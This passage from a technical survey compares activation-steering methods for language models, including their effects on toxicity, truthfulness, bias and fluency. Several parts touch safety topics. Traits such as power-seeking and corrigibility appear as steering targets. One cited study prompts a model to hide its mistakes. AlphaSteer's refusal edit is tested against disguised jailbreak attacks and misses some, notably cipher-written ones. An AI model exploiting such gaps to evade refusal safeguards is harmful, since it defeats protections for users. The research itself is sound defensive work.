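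A single affine map solves the problem by rotating 36 degrees and moving up by 0.1. A least-squares fit to the pairs would find the rotation, but MiMiC would not, because its matrix never rotates. The numbers 0 to 99 and 1 to 100 also have nearly the same covariance, so MiMiC would do little more than add the difference of means. The failure of a steering vector therefore doesn't prove that every linear edit would fail.

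### What predicts unreliable steering

Braun looked for measurable signs of unreliability in 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait of an AI assistant. For each set, Braun computed a CAA vector from 250 pairs, added it to layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun measured how much the vector changed the model's raw score for the answer that matched the trait, relative to its score for the other answer.

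The vectors worked on average, but about a third of the answers moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the trait.

Two measurements of the fitting data predicted which traits would be steerable. One was the average cosine similarity between the paired differences and the steering vector. The other was the distance between the two group means along the steering vector, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Across the 36 sets, both measurements had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect, with the share of answers that moved the wrong way, and with a ranking based on how steeply the scores rose with steering strength.

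Even the easiest traits to steer were far from the ideal case. In the most steerable sets, a typical paired difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, so the mean accounted for at most a quarter of the average squared length. In the least steerable sets, the ratio was above four, so the mean accounted for at most a sixteenth. The lengths of the differences varied about as much for steerable traits as for unsteerable ones, so disagreement in direction is the more likely cause of the higher ratio.

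Collecting more pairs would probably not help much, because for most traits, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500.

Changing the prompts didn't solve the problem either. Braun compared seven formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. Different formats produced vectors for the same trait with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no format was clearly best, and traits that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. Instructions and examples made the paired differences agree much more closely without making the vectors more reliable. This may be because a shared instruction adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component affects the answer. If so, high agreement is a useful sign of reliability only when it doesn't come from the prompt format.

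Braun also found directions that separated the two groups completely, even for traits that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that traits can be readable but unsteerable, because Braun fitted and tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, and a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. The study is also correlational and covers one model and one question format.

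### Overlapping concepts

Braun interprets scattered differences as a sign that the model represents the trait non-linearly. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that keeps the linear directions and drops only the assumption that unrelated concepts are perpendicular. A space with 4,096 coordinates has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of them must overlap.

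Suppose the ideal change for some text is (2, 0), the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept that keeps the text coherent. The steering vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) make the same angle with the ideal change, but the first is closer in direction to the target concept's part and the second to the other concept's part. According to the hypothesis, the first activates the target concept more readily.

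If the two concepts swapped contributions, the ideal change would still be (2, 0), but the second vector would work better. So we can't predict which vector will work from the ideal change alone.

In the full theory, the ideal change is the axis of a cylinder, and a plane perpendicular to the axis summarises the sideways parts. Some sectors of this plane help the target concept and others suppress it. Gao and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the difference vector can be used to predict the size of a steering vector's sideways part, but not which sector it falls in. In practice even the axis is unknown, because finding it requires the activation that the edit is supposed to produce.

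The reported evidence of this structure covers 100 concepts and several models. If overlap is the main cause of unreliable steering, replacing a straight path with a curved one would not remove the uncertainty, because we still would not know which concepts make up the change.

### Curved edits

Raval and colleagues argue that the activations themselves lie on curved surfaces. To test this, they trained variational autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates. They then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed versions. This ratio was often well above 1 and varied across four traits.

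A ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show curvature, because the paper's formula measures the path length in the units of the activations and the straight line in the units of the compressed coordinates. If the network doubled every compressed coordinate to recover the activation, the surface would be flat but the ratio would be 2.

Their edit, Curveball steering, works in four steps:

1. It converts activations to new coordinates with kernel principal component analysis, using a polynomial of degree 2 or 3. A straight line in these coordinates can be a curve in the original space.
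2. It computes the difference of means in the new coordinates and scales it to length one.
3. During generation, it converts the last token's activation, adds a multiple of that vector and converts the result back. The inverse is only approximate.
4. It adds back whatever part of the original activation the new coordinates failed to capture.

The table compares this with adding a difference of means in the ordinary space. For the first four traits, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of the matching answer. For the others, they are increases in a language model judge's score, out of 100, for text the model wrote. "Corrigibility" is willingness to accept correction.

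| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, linear / curved | Phi-3.5-mini, linear / curved |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 / 47 | 2.9 / 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 / 28 | 2.3 / 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 / 24 | 0.6 / 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 / 17 | 2.1 / 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 / 19.5 | 85 / 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 / 37.9 | 90 / 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 / 26.1 | 61 / 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 / 28.2 | 85 / 75 |

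The curved edit won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. When the model wrote its own text, the linear edit won four, the curved edit three, and one was a tie. On Llama, the linear edit was three times as effective for rudeness.

The scores measure the strength of the trait, not whether the text stayed fluent. Edit strengths in the two spaces also have different units, so the linear edit's tiny effects on Phi's multiple-choice answers might partly reflect a vector that was too short. The experiment supports curved edits for some traits on small models, but it doesn't show that linear edits are generally inadequate.

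Raval and colleagues suggest a check to run before choosing between the linear and curved edits. They measured the rank correlation between the size of each activation's curved movement and the distance to its paired activation. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where the curved edit did better on both models. It was −0.42 for corrigibility and between 0 and 0.14 for the four written traits. The check fits the Llama results fairly well but not the curved edit's large advantage on corrigibility with Phi.

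### A separate shift for each cluster

Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering (CHaRS), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the movements straight but lets them vary from place to place. Toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenity, and these may occupy different regions of the activation space. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore build the edit from clusters:

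1. They split the dispreferred activations into k clusters with means aᵢ, and the preferred ones into k clusters with means bⱼ. The clustering method, k-means, assigns each activation to the nearest cluster mean.
2. They pair the clusters by optimal transport. The result is a plan whose entry πᵢⱼ is the share of all activations that goes from dispreferred cluster i to preferred cluster j. It favours nearby clusters, but an added term spreads the shares out. If that term is weak, the plan is sharp and each cluster goes to one or a few others. If it is strong, the plan is blurred and each cluster goes a little to all of them.
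3. Each dispreferred cluster gets a shift Dᵢ, from its own mean to the weighted average of the preferred means it is sent to.
4. During generation, the edit replaces h with h + α Σ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ. The weights wᵢ(h) add up to 1 and are larger for big clusters and for clusters close to h.

The shifts come from clustering and a standard transport algorithm, without gradient training. But the weights depend on h, so the complete edit is non-linear and cannot be merged into the model's weights.

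On toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT. Both methods edited the layers in order.

| Model and edit | Toxic text, classifier / judge | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no edit | 2.93% / 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.03 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.67% / 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.77 |
| CHaRS | 0.53% / 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.69 |
| Llama3-8B, no edit | 4.80% / 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.52 |
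| Linear-AcT | 1.93% / 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.64 |
| CHaRS | 1.23% / 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no edit | 3.43% / 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.26 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.80% / 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.65 |
| CHaRS | 1.03% / 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.41 |

On every model, CHaRS produced less toxic text than Linear-AcT but had higher Wikipedia perplexity and lower MMLU scores. These losses are small, but the paper's claim that CHaRS does not degrade general ability is too strong. More importantly, the toxicity test doesn't include a plain mean shift, so it can't show whether the clusters caused the improvement. Giving each cluster its own spread in each coordinate brought no further gain.

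### Why the shifts average to the difference of means

Makarov proved that clustering can't change the average shift. Let pᵢ be the share of dispreferred activations in cluster i and qⱼ the share of preferred activations in cluster j. A transport plan must send out exactly what each dispreferred cluster contains and deliver exactly what each preferred cluster contains, so Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = pᵢ and Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = qⱼ. The shift is

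Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ πᵢⱼbⱼ − aᵢ

1. Multiplying by pᵢ gives pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢⱼbⱼ − pᵢaᵢ.
2. Summing over i and using Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = qⱼ gives Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ.
3. The average of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the whole group. The right-hand side is therefore μ₊ − μ₋.

The result is the same for any plan that matches the cluster sizes, whether sharp, blurred or random.

The plan affects how far each activation moves but not the average shift, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose three-quarters of the dispreferred activations lie at 0 and the rest at 4, while three-quarters of the preferred ones lie at 1 and the rest at 9. A sharp plan sends 0 to 1 and 4 to 9, so the shifts are 1 and 5. A completely blurred plan sends both clusters to the preferred mean, 3, so the shifts are 3 and −1. In both cases the weighted average shift is 2, which equals the difference of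 means, 3 − 1.

It follows that a clustered edit differs from the mean shift only where the weights depart from the cluster sizes:

Σ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ − (μ₊ − μ₋) = Σ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ)Dᵢ

In the example, both plans move a token with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 by 2. The sharp plan moves a token near the second cluster, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, by 4.6, while the blurred plan moves it by −0.6.

### What the clusters add in practice

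With the default settings in the CHaRS code, the weights stay close to the cluster sizes. Makarov found that, before the adjustment for cluster size, the largest weight for a typical token was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average movement was within 3% of the difference of means.

In the main experiment, Makarov compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, a plain mean shift, using the code that Abdullaev and colleagues released and editing every layer. Makarov decided in advance to count the methods as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. By this standard they were equivalent in all eight tests, which covered both measures on two models (Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B) at two strengths. The toxicity margin is about half the advantage that CHaRS had shown over Linear-AcT on Gemma. Makarov did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B,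 where the reported advantages were larger, and fitted each method only once.

The version that Makarov fitted on individual tokens can depart from the mean shift. It has 32 clusters, a sharp plan, and weights concentrated on the nearest clusters. The control is a nearly constant map with the same clusters and plan, but it weights all clusters almost equally, regardless of their size. It therefore moves all tokens in nearly the same way, though not exactly along the difference of means.

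The table shows how much toxicity remained with each map on 3,000 toxic prompts, relative to a mean shift of the same strength. Each map edits a single layer.

| Map | Gemma, strength 2 / 3 | Granite, strength 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Default CHaRS | +5% / +2% | +1% / +1% |
| Sharp, 32 clusters | −16% / −39% | −29% / −61% |
| Nearly constant | −22% / −30% | −14% / −29% |

With two other random starts of the clustering, the sharp map's advantage at strength 3 was still at least 37% on Gemma and 51% on Granite. In absolute terms, the number of toxic continuations fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite. At strength 1, the difference was not significant.

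The sharp map produced less fluent text than a mean shift of the same strength. But when the mean shift was strong enough to match the sharp map's toxicity, the sharp map's median perplexity was 7.2% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite, so its lower toxicity at equal strength wasn't just the result of a larger edit.

The control, a nearly constant map, removed up to 30% more of the remaining toxicity than the difference of means did, so much of the sharp map's gain may come from using a better single vector. The sharp map clearly beat the control on Granite but not on Gemma. Makarov did not test a random pairing of the same clusters or a single vector equal to the sharp map's average movement.

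The result also depends on the toxicity classifier. The main one was trained on the same collection of comments that the fitting data came from. On Granite, the advantage also appeared with two other classifiers, but on Gemma it appeared with only one of them, and only at strength 3. The other was trained on ToxiGen, which contains more implicit hate, so the sharp map may work mainly on swearing and slurs.

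If the weights are sharp, the plan has to be sharp too. With the CHaRS defaults, which give a more blurred plan, the 32-cluster map produced repeated fragments at strength 3. The one-dimensional example suggests that this happens because a blurred plan pulls every cluster toward the overall preferred mean, and a high strength pushes the activations past that mean.

### IDEEA: choosing one direction for each input

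IDEEA, the method by Wang and colleagues, selects one direction at a time instead of mixing several. Like inference-time intervention (ITI), it edits only the attention heads that are most informative about the trait. For each head, it forms two to six clusters on each side and matches them one to one.

Six clusters allow 720 matchings, and IDEEA picks the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity. During generation, it chooses among the matched directions using one of two rules. The nearest-cluster rule selects the direction that belongs to the closest cluster. The "min-perp" rule selects the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, to preserve as much of the original meaning as possible.

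Wang and colleagues state that the matched directions average to the difference of means if both sides have the same number of clusters. The argument in Makarov's proof guarantees this only when the clusters also have equal sizes. IDEEA can therefore change the average direction as well as adapt the direction to the input.

On TruthfulQA, IDEEA's average gain in answers that were both truthful and informative was 34.2% with min-perp and 28.5% with the nearest-cluster rule. ITI is the closest control because it adds one difference of means to the same kind of heads. It gained about half as much as min-perp on average but beat it on two of the six models.

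Choosing a direction for each input, as min-perp does, produced more informative answers than ITI's single vector, but no more truthful ones. Averaged over the six models, both methods raised the share of truthful answers from 87.1% in the unedited models to 90.4%. The share of informative answers rose from 72.8% to 75.9% with ITI and to 84.5% with min-perp. The judge counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a vector can raise the truthful share by making the model evasive.

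Constraining the clusters seems to help. When Wang and colleagues let each activation combine its nearest preferred and dispreferred clusters freely, the score was lower than with the nearest-cluster rule on all six models, by 3.3 points on average. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered it by another 4.1 points.

On toxic prompts with Llama 3-8B, min-perp gave safe responses 78.9% of the time, no better than ITI. The nearest-cluster rule reached 84.7%, and adding a single direction from a sparse autoencoder reached 91.7%. The test doesn't measure whether the responses were useful, but it is another case in which a different single vector did well against several.

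### Toxicity, bias and truthfulness compared

The best kind of edit depends on the behaviour, although the evidence is much thinner for some combinations than for others.

| Behaviour | Mean shift | Linear map that also changes the spread | Non-linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Removes most of it | MiMiC removes more at strength 1; rescaling single coordinates adds nothing | Default CHaRS equals the mean shift; a sharp map removes more at high strength |
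| Social bias | Works on dialect, varies on biographies | MiMiC is best on biographies, no better on dialect | Non-linear spectral editing gives a large gain on BBQ |
| Truthfulness | Provides most of the gain | Rescaling single coordinates adds a little | IDEEA makes answers more informative, not more truthful |

For toxicity, a mean shift is a sensible first choice. In Makarov's experiments it removed most of the toxicity at strength 3, and no more elaborate method has clearly outperformed it at moderate strength once the loss of fluency is taken into account. Whether MiMiC does better is still unclear, because Singh and colleagues compared it with a mean shift only at equal strength and on GPT-2 large. A sharp clustered map is worth considering when the remaining toxicity matters enough to justify strong steering.

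Bias is the hardest case to judge because the tests measure different things. The biography and dialect experiments show that an edit can hide an attribute from a classifier, but not that it changes the model's answers. The BBQ test scores answers, and linear spectral editing achieved almost nothing on it. That result is weak evidence about other linear edits, because spectral editing ignores a constant shift between the two groups. Comparing a mean shift, MiMiC and a non-linear edit directly on BBQ would be more informative than the existing results. These studies report no social bias results for CHaRS, IDEEA or Makarov's maps.

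The comparisons for truthfulness lack a full covariance map. Singh and colleagues tested MiMiC only on bias and toxicity, and Linear-AcT ignores correlations between coordinates. Among the edits tested, the choice between one vector and several depends on the fault being corrected. One vector did as well as several, on average, at correcting false answers, but selecting a direction for each input helped more when the model avoided answering.

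## How edits damage fluency and ability, and how the damage is limited

Raising the strength of an edit eventually does more harm than good. The model's text becomes repetitive, drifts off the subject or stops making sense, sometimes while standard benchmark scores still look normal. Several methods reduce the damage, and some of the most effective leave the activations of ordinary text almost unchanged. One of these, AlphaSteer, is a closed-form linear map.

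### Where the damage comes from

During training, each layer adapts to the activations that earlier layers normally produce. An edit can create activations unlike any of these, which later layers were not trained to handle. Much of the work on the problem starts from this explanation of the damage. AcT partly guards against it by editing only values within a certain range, called the transport support.

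An edit can also change an activation's length. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, found that activations in the same layer have nearly the same length in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Adding a vector v to h changes the squared length by 2h·v + ‖v‖², and the second term dominates when v is long. Normalisation layers then rescale the result, which shrinks the parts that the edit didn't touch. For example, adding (11, 0) to (5, 12) gives (16, 12), which raises the length from 13 to 20. Rescaling to length 13 gives (10.4, 7.8), so the second coordinate shrinks by about a third although the edit changed only the first.

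Removing a direction carries a different risk, because the direction may encode grammar or facts as well as the unwanted trait. GPT-2 wrote gibberish when ProFS was applied without its centring step, and Llama 2 gave about a third fewer correct answers to factual questions under the non-linear version of SEA.

Small errors also add up, because most methods edit every token. Each edited activation affects how the model processes later tokens, and any odd word becomes part of the text the model continues. If each token had an independent 1% chance of sending the text off course, 1% of one-token answers would go wrong, but about 95% of 300-token answers would. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Distribution Steering* that strong edits are generally acceptable when the model produces a single token but can cause longer text to collapse. In one of their examples, a steered reply ends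 up repeating the word "here".

### A formula for the decline

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward traits such as power-seeking and tracked two quantities as the strength increased. Each prompt came with two matched answers, one that showed the trait and one that didn't. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

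utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Preference rises as the model favours the answer with the trait. Utility falls as probability moves away from both answers.

Xu and colleagues assume that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from its natural range. They model the remaining reliability, or "validity", at strength λ as

D(λ) = (1 + (λ − λ₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here λ₀ is the strength at which validity peaks, L sets how far the edit can go before validity falls noticeably, and p sets how steeply it falls after that. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The two quantities then follow

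preference = (aλ + c)D(λ) + b

utility = uD(λ) + b′

where a measures how well the edit lines up with the trait, and c, b, u and b′ are constants. A stronger edit pushes preference up, but the loss of validity shrinks the gain. Utility receives no push and only declines.

Take a simple case with λ₀ = 0, L = 16, p = 1, a = 1 and c = b = 0.

| Strength | Validity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
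| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

Increasing the edit strength from 2 to 4 raises preference by a quarter but reduces validity by three-eighths. At a strength of 8, preference is the same as at 2, but validity is only a quarter of what it was at 2.

The formulas fit the measurements closely. For the difference of means, the average R² (the share of the variation the curve accounts for) was 0.97 or 0.98 for both quantities on both models. However, the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, so it could fit many smooth shapes, and the fit doesn't use any measured distance between an activation and its natural range. The result is therefore better evidence for the shape of the decline than for its explanation. The utility measure is also narrow, because it counts a fluent third answer as a failure.

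### Damage that benchmarks can miss

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to impersonations of famous scientists, on Llama 3.1 8B. They added a difference of means at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers out of 100. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that were prompted instead.

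These averages pool all the trials, apparently including many at strengths far above the useful range, so they probably exaggerate the damage from a well-tuned edit. As the edit strength rose, the trait became stronger and then weaker, as in the table above, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. For a "vegan" persona, a vector computed from more examples could be applied at a higher strength before the text collapsed.

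The damage also depended on the behaviour. Steering matched prompting on personality traits (trait scores of 90.8 against 87.9) but did much worse on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her, which a single added vector is unlikely to supply.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, tested whether ordinary benchmarks detect the damage. They amplified or suppressed six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous", in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by adding a difference of means to the residual stream. Coherence collapsed at high strengths, and earlier when the edit amplified a persona than when it suppressed one. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even after the text had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, declined modestly and only after coherence had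 dropped.

A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can miss damage from an edit because the model answers each question with one letter. Errors can't accumulate, and a shift that favours all four letters equally doesn't change the answer. The language model that judged coherence also marked answers down for hallucinations, so a fluent answer with invented facts could count as incoherent.

Edits sometimes lower MMLU scores. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues used system prompts to tell Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes or dismiss upset users, then edited its activations to restore honesty or compassion. Adding a constant vector lowered MMLU scores and two measures of general answer quality, even at settings that kept coherence within 10% of normal.

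In ten-turn conversations with an upset user, coherence declined under the constant vector but held up under two edits that changed only some tokens. In the honesty test, coherence stayed close to normal for five turns under all three edits, but the constant vector made the model repeat itself most, a difference that a single-turn coherence score would have missed.

### Why perplexity alone misleads

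Repetitive text scores well on perplexity because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Suppose a sentence has a perplexity of 10 and the edited model writes it ten times in a row. If the scoring model gives every token in the nine repeats a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole passage is only 1.4.

A successful edit can also worsen perplexity. Izawa and colleagues measured perplexity by running the steered text through the original model, which assigns low probability to text in an unusual persona even when the writing is fluent. On Qwen, amplifying and suppressing a persona worsened perplexity about equally, but amplifying reduced coherence much more.

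A useful test therefore combines perplexity with a count of repeated phrases and a rating of whether the answer makes sense. Herbster and colleagues counted reused sentences and repeated four-word sequences, and compared the counts with the unedited model's because some repetition is normal as a conversation grows.

### Comparing edits at equal effect

Comparing two edits at the same strength is informative when theory gives a reason to use a particular strength, such as 1 for MiMiC. But a strength of 1 can mean a small change for one method and a large change for another.

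To find out which method does less damage for the same benefit, researchers have to vary the strength of the edits and compare the damage at equal effect, as Makarov did for toxicity. They can also compare effects at equal damage, as Sun and colleagues did for Steer2Edit.

Izawa and colleagues used a version of the second approach to compare editing sites. For each site, they calculated the average trait score an edit could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona on Qwen, the score was 17.8 for editing the residual stream after the MLP and 60.7 for editing only three attention heads. Editing the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

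This remedy is still closed-form, because the edit is a difference of means and a dot product identifies the heads that contribute most to the persona. When the edit amplified harmful personas, however, editing the residual stream sometimes damaged MMLU and IFEval scores less than editing these heads did.

### What carries over to full linear maps

The three studies of coherence tested either added vectors or edits along a single direction. They did not test MiMiC, Linear-AcT, ProFS or SEA, so the effect of those maps on coherence in long conversations is unknown.

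The general shape of the decline probably carries over. Applying a map Wh + b at strength λ moves each activation h in a straight line, by λ((W − I)h + b), which depends on h. Xu and colleagues also tested trained changes to a weight matrix, which move activations by an amount that depends on their starting point too. Their curves fitted these changes just as well, with an average R² of 0.98 or 0.99.

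Full maps are probably riskier than added vectors when they reach the wrong activations. An added vector moves every activation the same distance, but a matrix can move an unusual activation much further than the ones in the fitting data. This may partly explain why MiMiC did more harm than the mean shift when Singh and colleagues edited every activation.

Stretching also compounds across layers. If maps stretched one direction of the residual stream by 10% at each of 20 layers, and nothing in between corrected it, the total stretch would be 6.7-fold. Projection doesn't compound, because removing the same direction twice has the same effect as removing it once.

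### AlphaSteer: a map that leaves ordinary prompts alone

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model refuse harmless ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, derived a linear map that adds almost nothing to ordinary prompts. It replaces h with h + λΔh, and they find the matrix Δ as follows:

1. Store the activations of ordinary prompts as the columns of a matrix H₀ and those of harmful prompts as the columns of H₁. Each activation comes from the last token of a prompt.
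2. Require ΔH₀ = 0, so that ordinary activations stay where they are. Every row of Δ must then be perpendicular to every ordinary activation. The vectors with this property form the null space of H₀.
3. Let P be the projection onto that null space. The SVD of H₀H₀ᵀ supplies it, because the directions with a singular value of zero span the null space. Setting Δ = MP satisfies the requirement for any matrix M.
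4. Let r be the refusal vector, the mean activation of prompts that the model refuses minus the mean of those it answers. Ask that ΔH₁ be close to R, a matrix with r in every column, by minimising ‖MPH₁ − R‖² + α‖MP‖². The second term keeps the map small, which reduces overfitting.
5. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives M(PH₁H₁ᵀP + αP) = RH₁ᵀP, so

M = RH₁ᵀP(PH₁H₁ᵀP + αP)⁺

(The paper prints the objective without squares on the norms, but its solution follows from the squared version.)

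The result is simpler than it looks. Every column of R is the same vector r, so Δ must have the form rwᵀ for some vector w, and the edit becomes

h + λ(wᵀh)r

AlphaSteer adds the usual refusal vector, multiplied by a linear score, to the model's activations. It uses regression to fit the score as close as possible to 1 on harmful prompts, while a null-space constraint keeps it at 0 on ordinary ones.

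Suppose that activations have three coordinates and ordinary prompts use only the first two. The null space is then the third coordinate. Two harmful prompts have activations (1, 1, 2) and (3, 0, 1), so their projections are 2 and 1. With α = 1, the score is the third coordinate multiplied by

(2 + 1) / (2² + 1² + 1) = 0.5

| Prompt | Activation | Amount of r added at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
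| Harmful, used in fitting | (1, 1, 2) | 1 |
| Harmful, used in fitting | (3, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| New ordinary prompt | (1, 2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| New harmful prompt | (2, 2, 0) | 0 |

The last two rows show how the method can fail. An unusual ordinary prompt gets a small push toward refusal, and a harmful prompt that resembles ordinary text gets none. Real activations also usually have some component in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest values as zero. The edit therefore still moves ordinary activations slightly.

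The tests used harmful requests disguised by seven kinds of attack. The table gives the average share of these requests that each model resisted, followed by a utility score that averages four tests: answering harmless questions that sound risky, following general instructions, and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | No edit | Refusal vector everywhere | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% / 67.1 | 100% / 29.1 | 92% / 67.3 |
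| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% / 77.6 | 100% / 19.7 | 97% / 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% / 63.8 | 99% / 2.4 | 98% / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the refusal vector's protection with almost no loss of utility. It did worst against requests written in cipher, where Llama resisted 63% of the attacks.

The refusal vector's utility scores were measured at a strength at which it blocks almost everything, so a weaker version would probably have reduced utility less. Sheng and colleagues also plotted utility against the share of attacks resisted, which is a fairer comparison. AlphaSteer's utility stayed high as resistance increased, while the utility of competing methods fell.

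The method suits refusal because the same response is appropriate for every harmful request. Truthfulness may be harder because questions that lead a model to a false answer may look much like other questions, which would leave no unused directions to base the score on.

### Editing only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues tested two selective edits. Both measure how far each activation lies along the honesty or compassion direction and leave it unchanged if it is already on the preferred side of a boundary. Otherwise, one edit moves the activation to a fixed target and the other reflects it across the boundary.

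Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the fixed target is at 2. The fixed-target edit moves activations at −1 and −0.1 to 2, while reflection moves them to 1 and 0.1 respectively. Reflection therefore moves activations near the boundary less. This matters because many neutral tokens on Llama lay near or below the honesty boundary. In that test, the fixed-target edit lowered general ability, while reflection preserved it best.

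Herbster and colleagues trained a classifier to find the direction and boundary, so their edits are not closed-form. A closed-form version should be possible, because the direction was close to the difference of means and the midpoint between the two means could serve as the boundary, but they didn't test one. Both versions would be non-linear because of the switch at the boundary.

### Setting the strength by distance

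In-Distribution Steering, by Vogels and colleagues, uses a difference of means but sets the strength separately for each activation, at the largest value that keeps the edited activation within the normal range of preferred activations.

The method first compresses activations with principal component analysis. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the preferred mean relative to the spread in each direction. Let z be the compressed activation, u the compressed steering vector, and μ₊ and Σ₊ the mean and covariance of the compressed preferred activations. The strength λ must satisfy

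(z + λu − μ₊)ᵀ Σ₊⁻¹ (z + λu − μ₊) ≤ ε²

where ε is the distance within which 95% of the preferred examples fall. The left side is quadratic in λ, so the quadratic formula gives the largest permitted strength. If no strength satisfies the condition, the method uses the one that brings the activation closest to the preferred mean.

For example, let z = (0, 0), u = (1, 0), μ₊ = (3, 1.5) and ε = 2.5, with Σ₊ equal to the identity. The condition becomes (λ − 3)² + 2.25 ≤ 6.25, so the largest permitted strength is 5. The method uses this strength, which moves the activation to (5, 0), at the far edge of the normal range and well past the preferred mean in the first coordinate.

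Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering with CAA and with MERA, which adjusts the strength of the edit according to a linear score. They measured success as the share of unsuitable answers that an edit corrects, which becomes negative when the edit does more harm than good. Averaged over six models and three tasks with free-form answers, In-Distribution Steering scored 0.55, CAA at a strength of 1 scored 0.32, and MERA scored 0.18. Their average perplexities were 4.7, 4.3 and 7.7, respectively.

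In-Distribution Steering had more effect than CAA, but it also steered more strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength across layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, compared with 0.08 for CAA. On the refusal task, where the two methods had nearly the same average effect (0.86 and 0.84), CAA had the lower perplexity, at 5.1 compared with 5.8. The evidence that adaptive strength preserves fluency at equal effect is therefore weak, although In-Distribution Steering did avoid MERA's collapses.

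Its safeguard is also incomplete, because the compressed activations retain only about 40% of the variance and the distance doesn't reflect abnormal changes in the rest. The method is still closed-form, since a formula sets the strength and no gradient training is needed. But the strength depends non-linearly on the activation, so no fixed matrix can reproduce the edit.

### Preserving length by reflection and rotation

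Householder Pseudo-Rotation, the 2024 method of Pham and Nguyen, changes an activation's direction without changing its length. It starts from the Householder reflection, a standard linear map from 1958:

h − 2(cᵀh / cᵀc)c

This reverses the part of h that lies along c and leaves the rest unchanged. For instance, with c = (1, 0), (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), and both vectors have length 5.

Pham and Nguyen train a linear classifier to supply c and a small neural network to predict an angle. They rotate each activation that the classifier labels undesirable by that angle, in the plane containing the activation and its reflection.

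On Llama 2-7B-Chat, the method raised the MC1 score on half of the TruthfulQA questions from 29.6% to 51.8%, while ITI reached 33.7%. Reflection without the predicted angle scored 30.1%, well within the margin of error of the unedited model's score. The reflection would be closed-form if c were a difference of means, but the gain came from the trained network.

With the rotation, perplexity on Wikipedia text remained at 13.7, whereas a strong ITI edit raised it to 134. On Llama 3, the same strong ITI edit raised it from 12 to more than 4,300. The rotation therefore barely disturbs ordinary text, perhaps partly because the method leaves many ordinary activations unedited. These perplexities don't measure how well the model writes when the edit is active. The share of Llama 2's own answers that were closer in wording to a correct reference than to an incorrect one rose only from 38.4% to 42.3%,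 compared with 41.6% for a mild ITI edit.

### Returning activations to their natural range

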